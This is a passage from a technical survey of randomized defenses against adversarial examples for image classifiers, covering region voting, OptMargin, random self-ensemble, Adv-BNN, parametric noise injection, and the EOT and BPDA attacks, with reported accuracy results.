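Even these figures overstate the protection, because they use the same k for every image. When Cao and Gong kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image and target, the attack still succeeded every time. The defense raised the average ℓ2 perturbation required from 2.01 to 2.65 on MNIST (about 32%) and from 0.18 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10 (about 44%).

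Cao and Gong objected that some of the MNIST images at k = 20 no longer looked like the original digit, so the true success rate was below 100%. They also suggested that attackers could change the optimization problem to suit the vote or look for adversarial examples that withstand random noise.

### OptMargin

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, did both. Their attack, OptMargin, replaces the vote with a small set of fixed points around the image and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong at all of them. It works as follows:

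1. Draw 19 random offsets v₁, …, v₁₉ that are at right angles to one another and have equal length. Set v₂₀ = 0, so that the image itself is also one of the points.
2. For each offset, run the network on x′ + vᵢ and compute the margin term from the C&W attack. With Z for the network's scores and y for the true class, this is ℓᵢ(x′) = max(0, Z(x′ + vᵢ)_y − max over j ≠ y of Z(x′ + vᵢ)_j).
3. Minimize the sum of the 20 terms together with the distortion: ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′)).
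4. Search over c, as in the ordinary C&W attack, to find the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

Every term depends on the network's scores at a known point, so the attacker can differentiate the whole sum. The calculation does not include the vote, so it does not matter that the vote has no useful gradient. He et al. used the same 20 offsets throughout to make the optimization more stable. Drawing new ones at each step would have made the attack a form of expectation over transformation.

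He and colleagues measured distortion by its root mean square (RMS), the ℓ2 length divided by √d, which gives the typical change to one pixel value. They tested the vote on 100 images from each dataset, using 100 points per vote and the values of r that Cao and Gong had reported. Their FGSM attack used an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy with and without the vote.

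| Images | MNIST, network alone | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, network alone | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| FGSM | 9% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| C&W ℓ2 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

OptMargin lowered the vote's accuracy to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. Planning for the vote required more distortion than C&W used. On MNIST, OptMargin's mean RMS distortion was 0.158, about twice C&W's 0.0732. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.13 on a scale of 0 to 255, only 37% more than C&W's 0.824 and still around one brightness level per value. In a smaller test on 450 ImageNet images, the vote classified 64% correctly under C&W and 16% under OptMargin, which again used about twice the distortion.

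The MNIST perturbations were visible, but He and colleagues judged that the original digits were still clear. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of about 4.4, more than the roughly 3.4 at which Cao and Gong had found some digits hard to recognize. The difference may come from the choice of targets, because an attack that must produce a particular digit may have to change more of the image than one that succeeds with any wrong digit.

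He and colleagues also combined the vote with PGD adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone raised the mean distortion C&W needed from 0.824 to 3.83. OptMargin needed 4.08 on the same network, only 7% more, and reduced the vote's accuracy to 5%. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the distortion C&W needed by only 20%, probably because the network was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, while the test measured RMS distortion. OptMargin needed about twice as much distortion as C&W, but the vote still classified only 10% of the resulting examples correctly.

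### Why 20 points are enough

OptMargin can defeat a vote over 100 new points by optimizing against only 20 fixed ones, even though 21 fixed patterns had only partly defeated random resizing. One reason is that OptMargin is designed to make the network wrong at all 20 points, while the vote fails as soon as one wrong class is the most frequent. The perturbation can therefore succeed without fooling the network at every new point.

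The attacker's offsets are also roughly two to three times as large as the defender's noise, so the attacker prepares for larger disturbances than the vote will apply to the image. He and colleagues used offsets with an RMS length of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.17 and 2.9 for the noise in the vote.

For a linear classifier, the 19 offsets move the image towards or away from the boundary by random amounts with a standard deviation equal to the offsets' RMS length. The largest of 19 such movements towards the correct class is typically about 1.8 standard deviations. To be misclassified at every point, the adversarial image must lie at least that far beyond the boundary. On CIFAR-10, this distance is five times the typical movement caused by the vote's noise, so almost every vote goes to the wrong class.

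On CIFAR-10, this calculation also predicts that OptMargin needs an ℓ2 perturbation about 15 longer than C&W's on the 0–255 scale, close to the measured difference of about 17. On MNIST, it predicts a difference of 0.55 on the 0–1 scale, but the measured difference was about 2.4, so the curvature of the boundary must matter much more there.

He and colleagues justified their choice of offsets by saying a random perturbation would probably lie between them. This cannot be literally true in thousands of dimensions, where a new random direction is almost at right angles to all 19. The offsets work more like a sample. If the network is wrong at 20 independent random points, it is probably wrong at most others, although the evidence is weaker here because the attack has fitted the image to those 20.

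Increasing the vote from 100 points to 1,000 would not fix this, because it would only measure each class's share more accurately, and the wrong class already has the largest share. It would also add more computation for the defender than for the attacker. OptMargin runs the network on 20 points at each step, so each step takes 20 times as much computation as a step of C&W, while the defender needs 100 times the computation of an ordinary prediction for every image, adversarial or not. The slowest attack took about eight minutes per image on one graphics processor.

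### Attacks by other routes

Two later evaluations confirmed that the missing gradient gave little protection. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) attacked region-based classification on 100 ImageNet images using an approximate gradient. They classified a single random point instead of taking a vote, arguing that averaging over the images would give the same result. With r = 0.1, the attack needed about 35 steps to give the target class an average probability of 0.6, and with r = 0.2 it needed about 100. Without randomness in the defense, the attack reached a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps. They concluded that the noise makes a white-box attack "moderately harder" but does not prevent it.

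*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an attack that uses only the class returned for each query. It finds a point near the decision boundary, submits random variations of it and uses the returned classes to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class. With 2,000 queries per image, it defeated the region vote on MNIST 82% of the time within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and 93% within an ℓ2 limit of 3.0. The vote's randomness slowed the search slightly, because the classes returned near the boundary varied from query to query.

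An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 is large, but a network can withstand perturbations of that size on MNIST. Even with 50,000 queries, the same attack succeeded only 11% of the time against a network trained with PGD adversarial training.

### The boundaries around OptMargin examples

He and colleagues also asked whether a defender could learn more by looking beyond the hypercube. They moved away from each image in random directions (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST) until the network's predicted class changed, and recorded the distance and the new class for each direction.

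Ordinary C&W examples were close to a boundary in most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the correct one, which is why the vote recovers it. OptMargin examples were further from the boundary, with a median distance greater than the distance from the example to a typical point sampled for the vote. They were still closer to a boundary than clean images were, and a single neighbouring class tended to surround them more completely.

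No simple threshold on these distances separated OptMargin examples from clean images on MNIST, so He and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish them. For the ordinary MNIST network, this detector wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean images and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the rates were 3.6% and 1.2%, though the test had only 100 examples.

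The detector depended heavily on being trained on the attack it had to detect. When He and colleagues trained it only on ordinary C&W examples, it missed 74.1% of the OptMargin examples on MNIST. It also missed 32.9% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, even after training on them. Collecting the distances for one clean image took about 70 seconds in the slowest case. He and colleagues warned that a better attack might produce examples whose surroundings look like those of clean images, and left the question open.

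*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports such an attack on a later detector, which flags inputs whose class scores change too much when it adds noise. The detector's developers had reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack used PGD to match the scores of a clean image from another class, so that the adversarial example would look as ordinary to the detector as that image. With a single type of noise, the detector caught 17% of these examples. When the attack also matched the scores averaged over noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong on every image.

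## Random self-ensemble and networks trained with noise layers

Cao and Gong's region vote used a network trained without noise, so it could add only a little noise before accuracy fell. Random self-ensemble (RSE) adds far more noise and trains the network with it. Liu, Cheng and colleagues described the method in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* in December 2017 and presented a revised version at a computer vision conference in 2018. RSE kept some of its robustness when other researchers attacked it with averaged gradients, probably because training with noise had changed the network.

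### A noise layer before every convolution

RSE puts a noise layer in front of each convolution in the network, where a convolution applies small filters at every position of its input. The noise layer adds independent Gaussian noise to every value, with σ = 0.2 for the image and σ = 0.1 for the inputs to later convolutions. On CIFAR-10, the noise on the image alone has about 17 times the standard deviation of the noise in Cao and Gong's vote.

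Liu and colleagues started by observing that an ensemble of several networks is often more robust than a single network. Storing an ensemble takes a lot of space, since 100 copies of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, would take up 24 GB. With noise layers, each draw of the noise ε turns the same weights into a slightly different network f_ε, so one set of weights provides an unlimited number of networks. These networks are much more alike than separately trained ones because they share all their weights.

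Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a training image x with its label y.
2. Draw new noise for every noise layer.
3. Compute the loss ℓ(f_ε(x), y) and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights by a small step that lowers this loss.

To classify an image, RSE runs the network n times with new noise each time, adds up the class probabilities and returns the class with the highest total. This is a majority vote in the sense used here. Training takes hardly any more computation than usual, but each prediction takes n times as much.

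### Why the network has to train with the noise

When Liu and colleagues added the noise layers to a CIFAR-10 network trained without them, accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%, even with averaging (guessing would give 10%). Dziedzic and Krishnan found the same problem at a much lower noise level. Noise with σ = 0.02 at test time made their network's predictions random, and they had to train with noise to restore its accuracy.

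Adding noise only to the image reduces accuracy much less. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added noise of σ = 0.02 to the input of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy fell from 91.34% to 87.56%. The two experiments used different networks, but the gap suggests that noise builds up as each layer adds its own.

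Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, training with noise and predicting without it. This network lost accuracy under weaker attacks than full RSE did, so the noise at test time also contributed to robustness. Dziedzic and Krishnan needed noise in all the layers to reach high robustness, and found that the type of noise made no difference.

Training does not recover all the lost accuracy. Byun and colleagues measured 83.40% accuracy on clean images for RSE, about 8 percentage points below the same network without a defense. Li and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the RSE paper, also call the loss "non-negligible".

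### What the two theoretical arguments prove

Liu and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for RSE. One explains why the averaged network should be accurate. Let p_ε be the probability that the network assigns to the true class on one noisy pass. Training minimizes the average of −log p_ε, whereas prediction uses the average of p_ε itself. The function −log is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

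E[−log p_ε] ≥ −log E[p_ε]

The noisy training loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss of the averaged network. For example, if half of the noise draws give the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the noisy training loss is 1.20 and the averaged network's loss is 0.69.

This inequality holds for any network, but only at the input where one evaluates it. Training makes the left side small on images like those in the training set, but an attacker moves to a nearby image, where the left side may be too large for the bound to be useful. Liu and colleagues also replace the true class on the right side with the predicted class. The inequality remains valid but is less informative, because a network can be confident in a wrong prediction.

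Their other argument is about robustness. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss gives

E[ℓ(f_ε(x), y)] ≈ ℓ(f₀(x), y) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

Here f₀ is the network without noise, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise. Its trace Tr(H) sums the curvature over all directions. The first-order term disappears because the noise has zero mean. Training with noise therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on curvature.

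Liu and colleagues then replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance t never changes the loss by more than Lt. A small enough L would limit what any attacker could do, but the replacement doesn't follow from the expansion.

The expansion is accurate only for small noise, but σ = 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 image gives a noise vector with a norm of about 11. Liu and colleagues also assume that the loss is convex in the noise, which rules out negative curvature. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, so positive and negative curvature can cancel in the trace.

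Even a convex loss can have low curvature and a steep slope, since a linear function can be arbitrarily steep and still have a Hessian of zero. In logistic regression with weights w, the trace of the Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the true class. The penalty discourages large weights when the model is unsure but almost vanishes when p is close to 1, as it is for most training images once the model is well trained.

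Training also lowers the penalty only on average over the training images, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to hold everywhere, and the argument gives no way to compute L for the finished network. The argument therefore cannot guarantee that a prediction withstands a perturbation of any particular size. The Gaussian noise on the image could have supported such a guarantee through a different proof. Liu and colleagues knew of a closely related method derived from differential privacy, but thought that regularization and ensembles explained robustness better.

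### Results against the C&W attack

The main experiments used VGG16, a standard convolutional network that correctly classifies 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images without a defense. Liu and colleagues ran the untargeted C&W attack with fixed values of c, the weight the attack places on misclassification. RSE averaged its predictions over 50 random draws of the noise. The table compares RSE with defensive distillation, adversarial training on FGSM examples, and Zantedeschi and colleagues' defense, which combines noise in training with capped units.

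| Defense | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.06 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 27.00% | 9.81% | 4.13% | 3.69% | 1.44% |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88% | 17.69% | 4.56% | 3.13% | 1.44% |
| Training noise and capped units | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
| RSE | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |

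RSE did best at every value of c, but equal values of c do not mean equal perturbations. Halving all of a network's scores leaves its predictions and decision boundaries unchanged, but the attack then needs twice the c to succeed. Training with noise may well make the scores change more gradually, so scaling could account for part of RSE's lead.

Liu and colleagues also compared the networks at equal distortion, which avoids this problem. At an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against the undefended network and about 20% against RSE. This is strong evidence that RSE helped against small perturbations. However, the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations up to about eight times as large in ℓ2 length.

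In a comparison, PGD adversarial training did slightly better than random self-ensemble (RSE) but took about ten times as long to train.

Averaging 50 draws gave about 8 percentage points more accuracy than a single draw for c below 0.4, and ten draws were nearly as good as 50. Above c = 1, where the average perturbation exceeded 0.93, the single draw did better. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the noisy networks are wrong in that range, so averaging helps the attacker.

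### How much the attacker knew

The conference version of the paper assumes that the attacker knows the randomization procedure. Liu and colleagues changed the objective of the C&W attack to match, following a method that Athalye and Carlini had proposed for ensembles. With g_ε for the margin term on one noisy pass, an objective of this kind is

‖x′ − x‖² + c · E[g_ε(x′)]

The attacker estimates the average from new draws at each step. Most randomized defenses of the time, including random resizing and random crops, had not been tested against such an attack.

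But the adapted attack may not have been much stronger than the ordinary one. The first version of the paper does not mention adapting the attack and lists a noise level of 0.4 on the image rather than the later version's 0.2, yet it reports the same 86% accuracy at c = 0.03 and the same 8-point gain from averaging. The change in noise level could be a correction. An RSE network draws new noise on every pass, so ordinary C&W already roughly follows the averaged objective with one draw per step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, make this point about attacks on random networks in general. If the RSE experiments also used one draw per step, their gradients were noisy and the reported accuracy is probably too high.

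### RSE under averaged gradients

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, attacked RSE and 15 other models. They used the developers' own trained networks, and their white-box attacks on random defenses followed the expected gradient. The table gives results for 20 steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random starting point. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The last column gives the median size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fooled the network.

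| Network | Clean images | BIM, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | Median smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.002 |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 0.018 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 0.030 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 0.037 |

Fooling RSE took a perturbation nine times as large as fooling the undefended network, but RSE was only about half as accurate under attack as the network with PGD adversarial training. The comparison somewhat favours the adversarially trained network, which had a larger architecture and had trained against this kind of ℓ∞ perturbation. But the attack ran for only 20 steps, so RSE's true accuracy at this perturbation limit may be below 23.5%.

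Ford and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers helps explain why RSE did well in its original tests but much worse here. If a trained network misclassifies only 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.2, the formula gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.47 to the decision boundary. That is more than twice the 0.21 at which RSE resisted most C&W attacks, but well short of the 1.7 that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. This is only a rough estimate because RSE also adds noise inside the network and real decision boundaries are curved.

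Attacks without access to gradients did much worse. Under NES, which estimates the gradient from the network's scores on slightly changed images, RSE kept an accuracy of 79.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the random predictions. Their version of NES changed pixel values by amounts on the order of 0.001, so noise of σ = 0.2 would have hidden the resulting differences in the scores. Another query attack, which learns a distribution of perturbations instead of estimating a gradient, lowered the accuracy to 48.6%. Since attackers with gradients lowered it to 23.5%, the high accuracy under NES is mostly due to the weakness of that attack.

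In 2021, Li and colleagues found that RSE performed about as well as PGD adversarial training in PGD tests on CIFAR-10, though TRADES did best against strong attacks. They describe a standard PGD attack and do not mention averaging gradients, which could partly explain why their result was more favourable to RSE than that of Dong and colleagues.

Stronger attacks therefore weakened RSE but did not break it. It kept some robustness at a limit where the undefended network had none, whereas OptMargin had defeated the region vote almost completely. Researchers moved on mainly because adversarial training gave more robustness at a similar accuracy on clean images, and because smoothing with Gaussian noise on the image alone came with a proof of robustness.

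### Adv-BNN

Two successors to RSE combined noise with adversarial training. Adv-BNN, by some of the same researchers, uses a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Each pass through the network draws its weights as

wᵢ = μᵢ + exp(sᵢ) · εᵢ

where εᵢ is standard Gaussian noise. Training learns both the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation exp(sᵢ), whereas in RSE the developers choose the noise level by hand.

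Adv-BNN trains on adversarial examples generated by PGD with new weights drawn at each step. The loss also penalizes weight distributions for moving away from a fixed Gaussian. This penalty grows without limit as a standard deviation approaches zero, so training cannot remove the noise. Liu and colleagues report that Adv-BNN was 14 percentage points more accurate than both RSE and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.035.

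Their attack also used one draw per step. They reasoned that many such steps would maximize the average loss, just as training on random examples minimizes it. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, objected that the gradient from a single draw can point in an unrepresentative direction, and averaged the gradient over several draws before each step.

Averaging the gradient over several noise draws can help PGD when it uses only the gradient's sign. If the noise in one pixel's gradient is ten times as large as the mean, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time and an average of 40 draws gives it 74% of the time. Averaging therefore moves the pixel in the right direction about six times as fast per step. More steps do not fully make up for noisy signs, because wrong signs keep moving the pixel back from the edge of its allowed range.

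Zimmermann tested the developers' trained network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 150 attack steps and 40 draws per prediction. Problems in the published code ruled out the other datasets. Zimmermann also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network to get a stronger baseline. Averaging makes no difference for that network because its gradients are not random.

| Network | Clean images | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
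|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

When the attack used averaged gradients, Adv-BNN lost its 7-point lead over ordinary adversarial training at the smaller limit and did worse at the larger one. It kept a 6-point lead on clean images. Using averaged gradients in training as well made the network slightly more robust than the baseline but removed its lead on clean images. Zimmermann thought the remaining difference in robustness could come from the choice of training settings. The results suggest that the random weights added little or nothing to the robustness Adv-BNN got from adversarial training on this dataset.

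### Parametric noise injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, also let training set the noise level. Their method, PNI, can add noise to a layer's weights or to its activations:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + αᵢ · η

Here vᵢ is one of the values, η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the values in that layer, and αᵢ is a learned coefficient. By default, PNI adds noise to the weights and uses a single coefficient per layer, so when α = 0.1, the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of the layer's weights.

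Scaling the noise this way addresses a weakness of RSE, whose inner noise is fixed at σ = 0.1, so training can reduce its effect by enlarging the activations. PNI's noise grows with the values, but training could instead shrink α. Noise usually raises the loss on clean images, so the adversarial examples in PNI's training presumably keep training from removing it.

Rakin and colleagues report that PNI improved robustness against PGD, C&W, FGSM and two kinds of black-box attack. In Byun and colleagues' comparison, PNI correctly classified 85.15% of clean CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than RSE. But PNI is hard to evaluate for the same reasons as Adv-BNN, because its gradients are random and its training already includes a defense that works without noise. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) uses PNI as its test case and warns that a defense can pass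 the standard checks for misleading gradients and still be less robust than it appears.

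## Expectation over transformation and the re-evaluation of 2018

The averaged gradients that weakened RSE and Adv-BNN come from an attack called expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation that works on average over all the random values a model might draw. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against the randomized defenses that ICLR had just accepted, reducing their accuracy to zero. One of those results came from an incorrect implementation of the defense, and breaking the correct version required a different attack.

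### A detector based on dropout

Two months before EOT appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already optimized over random draws to defeat a detector. Feinman and colleagues had proposed it earlier that year. They left dropout switched on at test time, ran the network several times on the same image and measured how much its answers varied. If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities on run r, the detector computes

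U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ F_r(x)‖²

over L runs, which is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. It flags the image if U(x) is above a threshold. Feinman and colleagues hoped that a natural image would get the same label whichever units dropout removed, while an adversarial one would not.

With 30 runs per image, the detector caught 96% of the MNIST examples that FGSM and another simple attack produced, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. It caught 75% of C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then tried to attack the network and the detector together by turning U(x) into the score of an extra class, "adversarial". The detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples. They concluded that the attack failed because U depends on probabilities, which vary by orders of magnitude, so no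 constant c in the C&W objective balanced the terms.

Their next attack did not use U. They sampled K dropout patterns and kept them fixed, which gave them K ordinary networks, and summed the networks' C&W margin terms, as OptMargin later did with its fixed points. If all K networks assign the image to the target class, other dropout patterns will probably do the same, and the variance will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

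The detector did make the attacker change the image more. On MNIST, the mean ℓ2 perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to becoming visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner compared this increase to the one needed to fool an unknown network, since perturbations that transfer between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks must be about four times as large as usual. Of the ten detectors they studied, this was the only one they did not consider completely broken, and they called randomization the most promising direction for future work.

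### Objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues had a different problem. An adversarial image made in the usual way often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. They therefore chose a distribution T of transformations t, covering such things as rotation, lighting and camera noise, and maximized

E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

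over x′, where the expectation is over draws of t from T. The first term rewards the target class. The second penalizes visible changes, which they measured in LAB, a colour space where distance roughly matches the difference a person perceives. They compared the images after the transformation because x can be the surface texture of a three-dimensional object, and a viewer sees only the rendered object.

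The attack draws new transformations at every step and computes the gradient through them. This is possible with rendering because, for a given pose, each screen pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Computing the weights for a new pose is slow, so the team averaged over 40 poses per step and replaced at least eight of them each time.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tested flat images, making one adversarial version of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for an undefended Inception-v3. Under new random transformations of these images, the network returned the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional adversarial objects, it returned the chosen wrong class 83.4% of the time.

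The 2018 conference version of the paper also describes two 3D-printed objects, a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The team took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of them, gave another wrong label in 16% and labelled it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. After "rifle", for example, the turtle's most common label was "revolver". The network correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects every time.

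A white-box attacker on a randomized defense has an easier task in one respect, because the attacker knows the defense's distribution exactly. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" relied on guesses about how lighting, cameras and printing errors would vary. Its two-dimensional adversarial images already withstood rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4 and shifts to any position in the frame, a wider range than random resizing and padding uses. The attack penalized visible changes but set no ℓ∞ limit, so these results did not show whether it would also work within a small fixed perturbation budget.

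### The gradient of an average

EOT relies on the identity

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

On the left is the gradient of the model's average output, which the attacker wants but usually cannot compute exactly. On the right is the average of ordinary gradients, one for each draw of t. The attacker can estimate it from k draws:

(1/k) · (∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(t_k(x)))

The same identity holds with the loss in place of f. *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) gives this version of EOT, which is PGD with the averaged loss gradient as a substitute for the ordinary one. It works as follows:

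1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the perturbation limit.
2. Draw k new sets of the defense's random values.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards once for each set, and average the k loss gradients.
4. Move every pixel value by a small amount in the direction of the average gradient's sign.
5. Project the result back into the allowed set and return to step 2.
6. After the last step, test the image on draws that the attack has not used.

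The identity requires that t have the same distribution for every x, and that f(t(x)) change continuously with x and not too steeply. A network with ordinary layers meets these conditions when the defense adds Gaussian noise to the image or resizes it. Such networks have kinks where the gradient is undefined, but these rarely matter because almost no draw lands exactly on one.

Class labels violate the continuity condition. For example, a classifier that returns 1 if a number x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is positive, and 0 otherwise, has an average output of Φ(x/σ), which rises smoothly with x. But for any single noise draw, the output is flat except at one jump, so its slope is almost always zero, and averaging the slopes over many draws also gives zero. An attacker therefore has to differentiate the network's scores instead of its labels.

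Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) breaks the other condition, because the chance q that a unit survives depends on its activation h, which depends on the image x. Backpropagation treats the set of surviving units as fixed, so it includes the effect of x on the rescaled value h/q but misses its effect on the chance of survival. If the layer's total activation is held fixed, the unit's expected output is h, which has slope 1 in h. The backpropagated slope has an average of only 1 − hq′/q, where q′ is the rate at which q rises with h, no matter how many random draws are averaged. At the recommended setting in a wide layer, that comes to 0.42 for a unit of average activation and 0.05 for one at a tenth of the average.

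### Average loss and average output

When a defense averages its class probabilities over many draws, its answer depends on F(x) = E[f(t(x))]. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that F is a deterministic classifier even though t is random. An attacker trying to make F misclassify x should raise the loss of the average output, −log E[p], where p is the probability of the true class on one draw. Many EOT attacks instead raise the average loss, E[−log p].

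These objectives can rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are two classes, and one perturbation lowers p to 10⁻⁹ on 10% of the draws but leaves it at 0.9 on the rest. The average loss is 2.17, but the average of p is 0.81, so the defense still classifies the input correctly. Another perturbation lowers p to 0.2 on every draw. Its average loss is lower, at 1.61, even though it makes the defense misclassify the input. The loss of the average output ranks the two correctly, since it is 0.21 for the first perturbation and 1.61 for the second.

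To attack the average output, one averages the k outputs, computes the loss once and backpropagates. The resulting loss estimate is slightly biased for small k, because the logarithm of a sample average is not an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Averaging the losses instead has an advantage for a targeted attack like the one on the turtle, because a pose in which the target class has almost no probability adds a large loss, so the optimization concentrates on the poses where the attack still fails.

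A single-draw prediction uses neither average. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore describes EOT as a transfer attack, since it optimizes against the average model and is then tested on one random instance. In the paper's experiments on defenses built from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, the gradient of a single draw was only slightly closer to the EOT gradient than to the gradient of another draw. An EOT attack can therefore fail on some draws even if it optimizes the average well.

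How evaluators count successes matters for the same reason. *Stochastic Security* argues that they should judge a random defense by F and estimate F from enough draws before calling an image broken. According to the paper, most evaluations had used either one draw or as many as the attack used, typically 10 to 30, so borderline images could count as broken by chance.

### How many draws each step needs

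Averaging k draws divides the standard deviation of the gradient by √k. Suppose again that the noise in one pixel's gradient is ten times as large as the mean. If the noise is Gaussian, the averaged gradient has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1√k). The table shows the effect on a PGD attack that uses only the sign. The third column gives the net number of steps in the right direction from 1,000 gradient computations, if the pixel is free to move. The last column gives the pixel's average position after a long attack with a limit of ε and a step size of ε/10.

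| Draws per step | Right sign | Net steps from 1,000 gradients | Average final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 80 | 0.50ε |
| 10 | 62% | 25 | 0.85ε |
| 100 | 84% | 7 | 0.98ε |

Using one draw per step makes the most progress for the same computation, because the errors of many small steps partly cancel, but it is worst at holding the pixel near the edge of its range. A smaller step reduces this problem. With a step of ε/100, even the single-draw attack ends at 0.94ε on average, though it needs many more steps. Step size, number of steps and draws per step are therefore partly interchangeable. The calculation assumes that the mean gradient stays the same as the image changes, which is only roughly true of a network.

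In practice, a few draws have often been enough. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) tested several random defenses and found no significant gain from more than ten draws per step. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against a network that randomizes its internal features. Averaging adds little when the gradients are similar across draws, or when the attack takes enough steps for the noise to average out over them.

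### Operations without a useful gradient

EOT cannot help when the gradient of every draw is useless. Reducing an image to 3 bits of colour depth, for example, rounds each value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner handled such operations with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the operation, so that the defended classifier is f(g(x)). The attack runs the real g on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. Many defenses are meant to leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function:

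∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

For colour reduction, this means rounding the image, computing the network's gradient at the rounded image and applying that gradient to the original. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Researchers already used this special case, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks with discrete units.

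When g is not close to the identity, the attacker needs a better approximation of it. Thermometer encoding, another ICLR 2018 defense, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds the value exceeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each hard threshold with a gradual ramp, again only on the backward pass. Using the ramp on both passes was many times less effective, because the attack then optimized against a different model from the one being defended.

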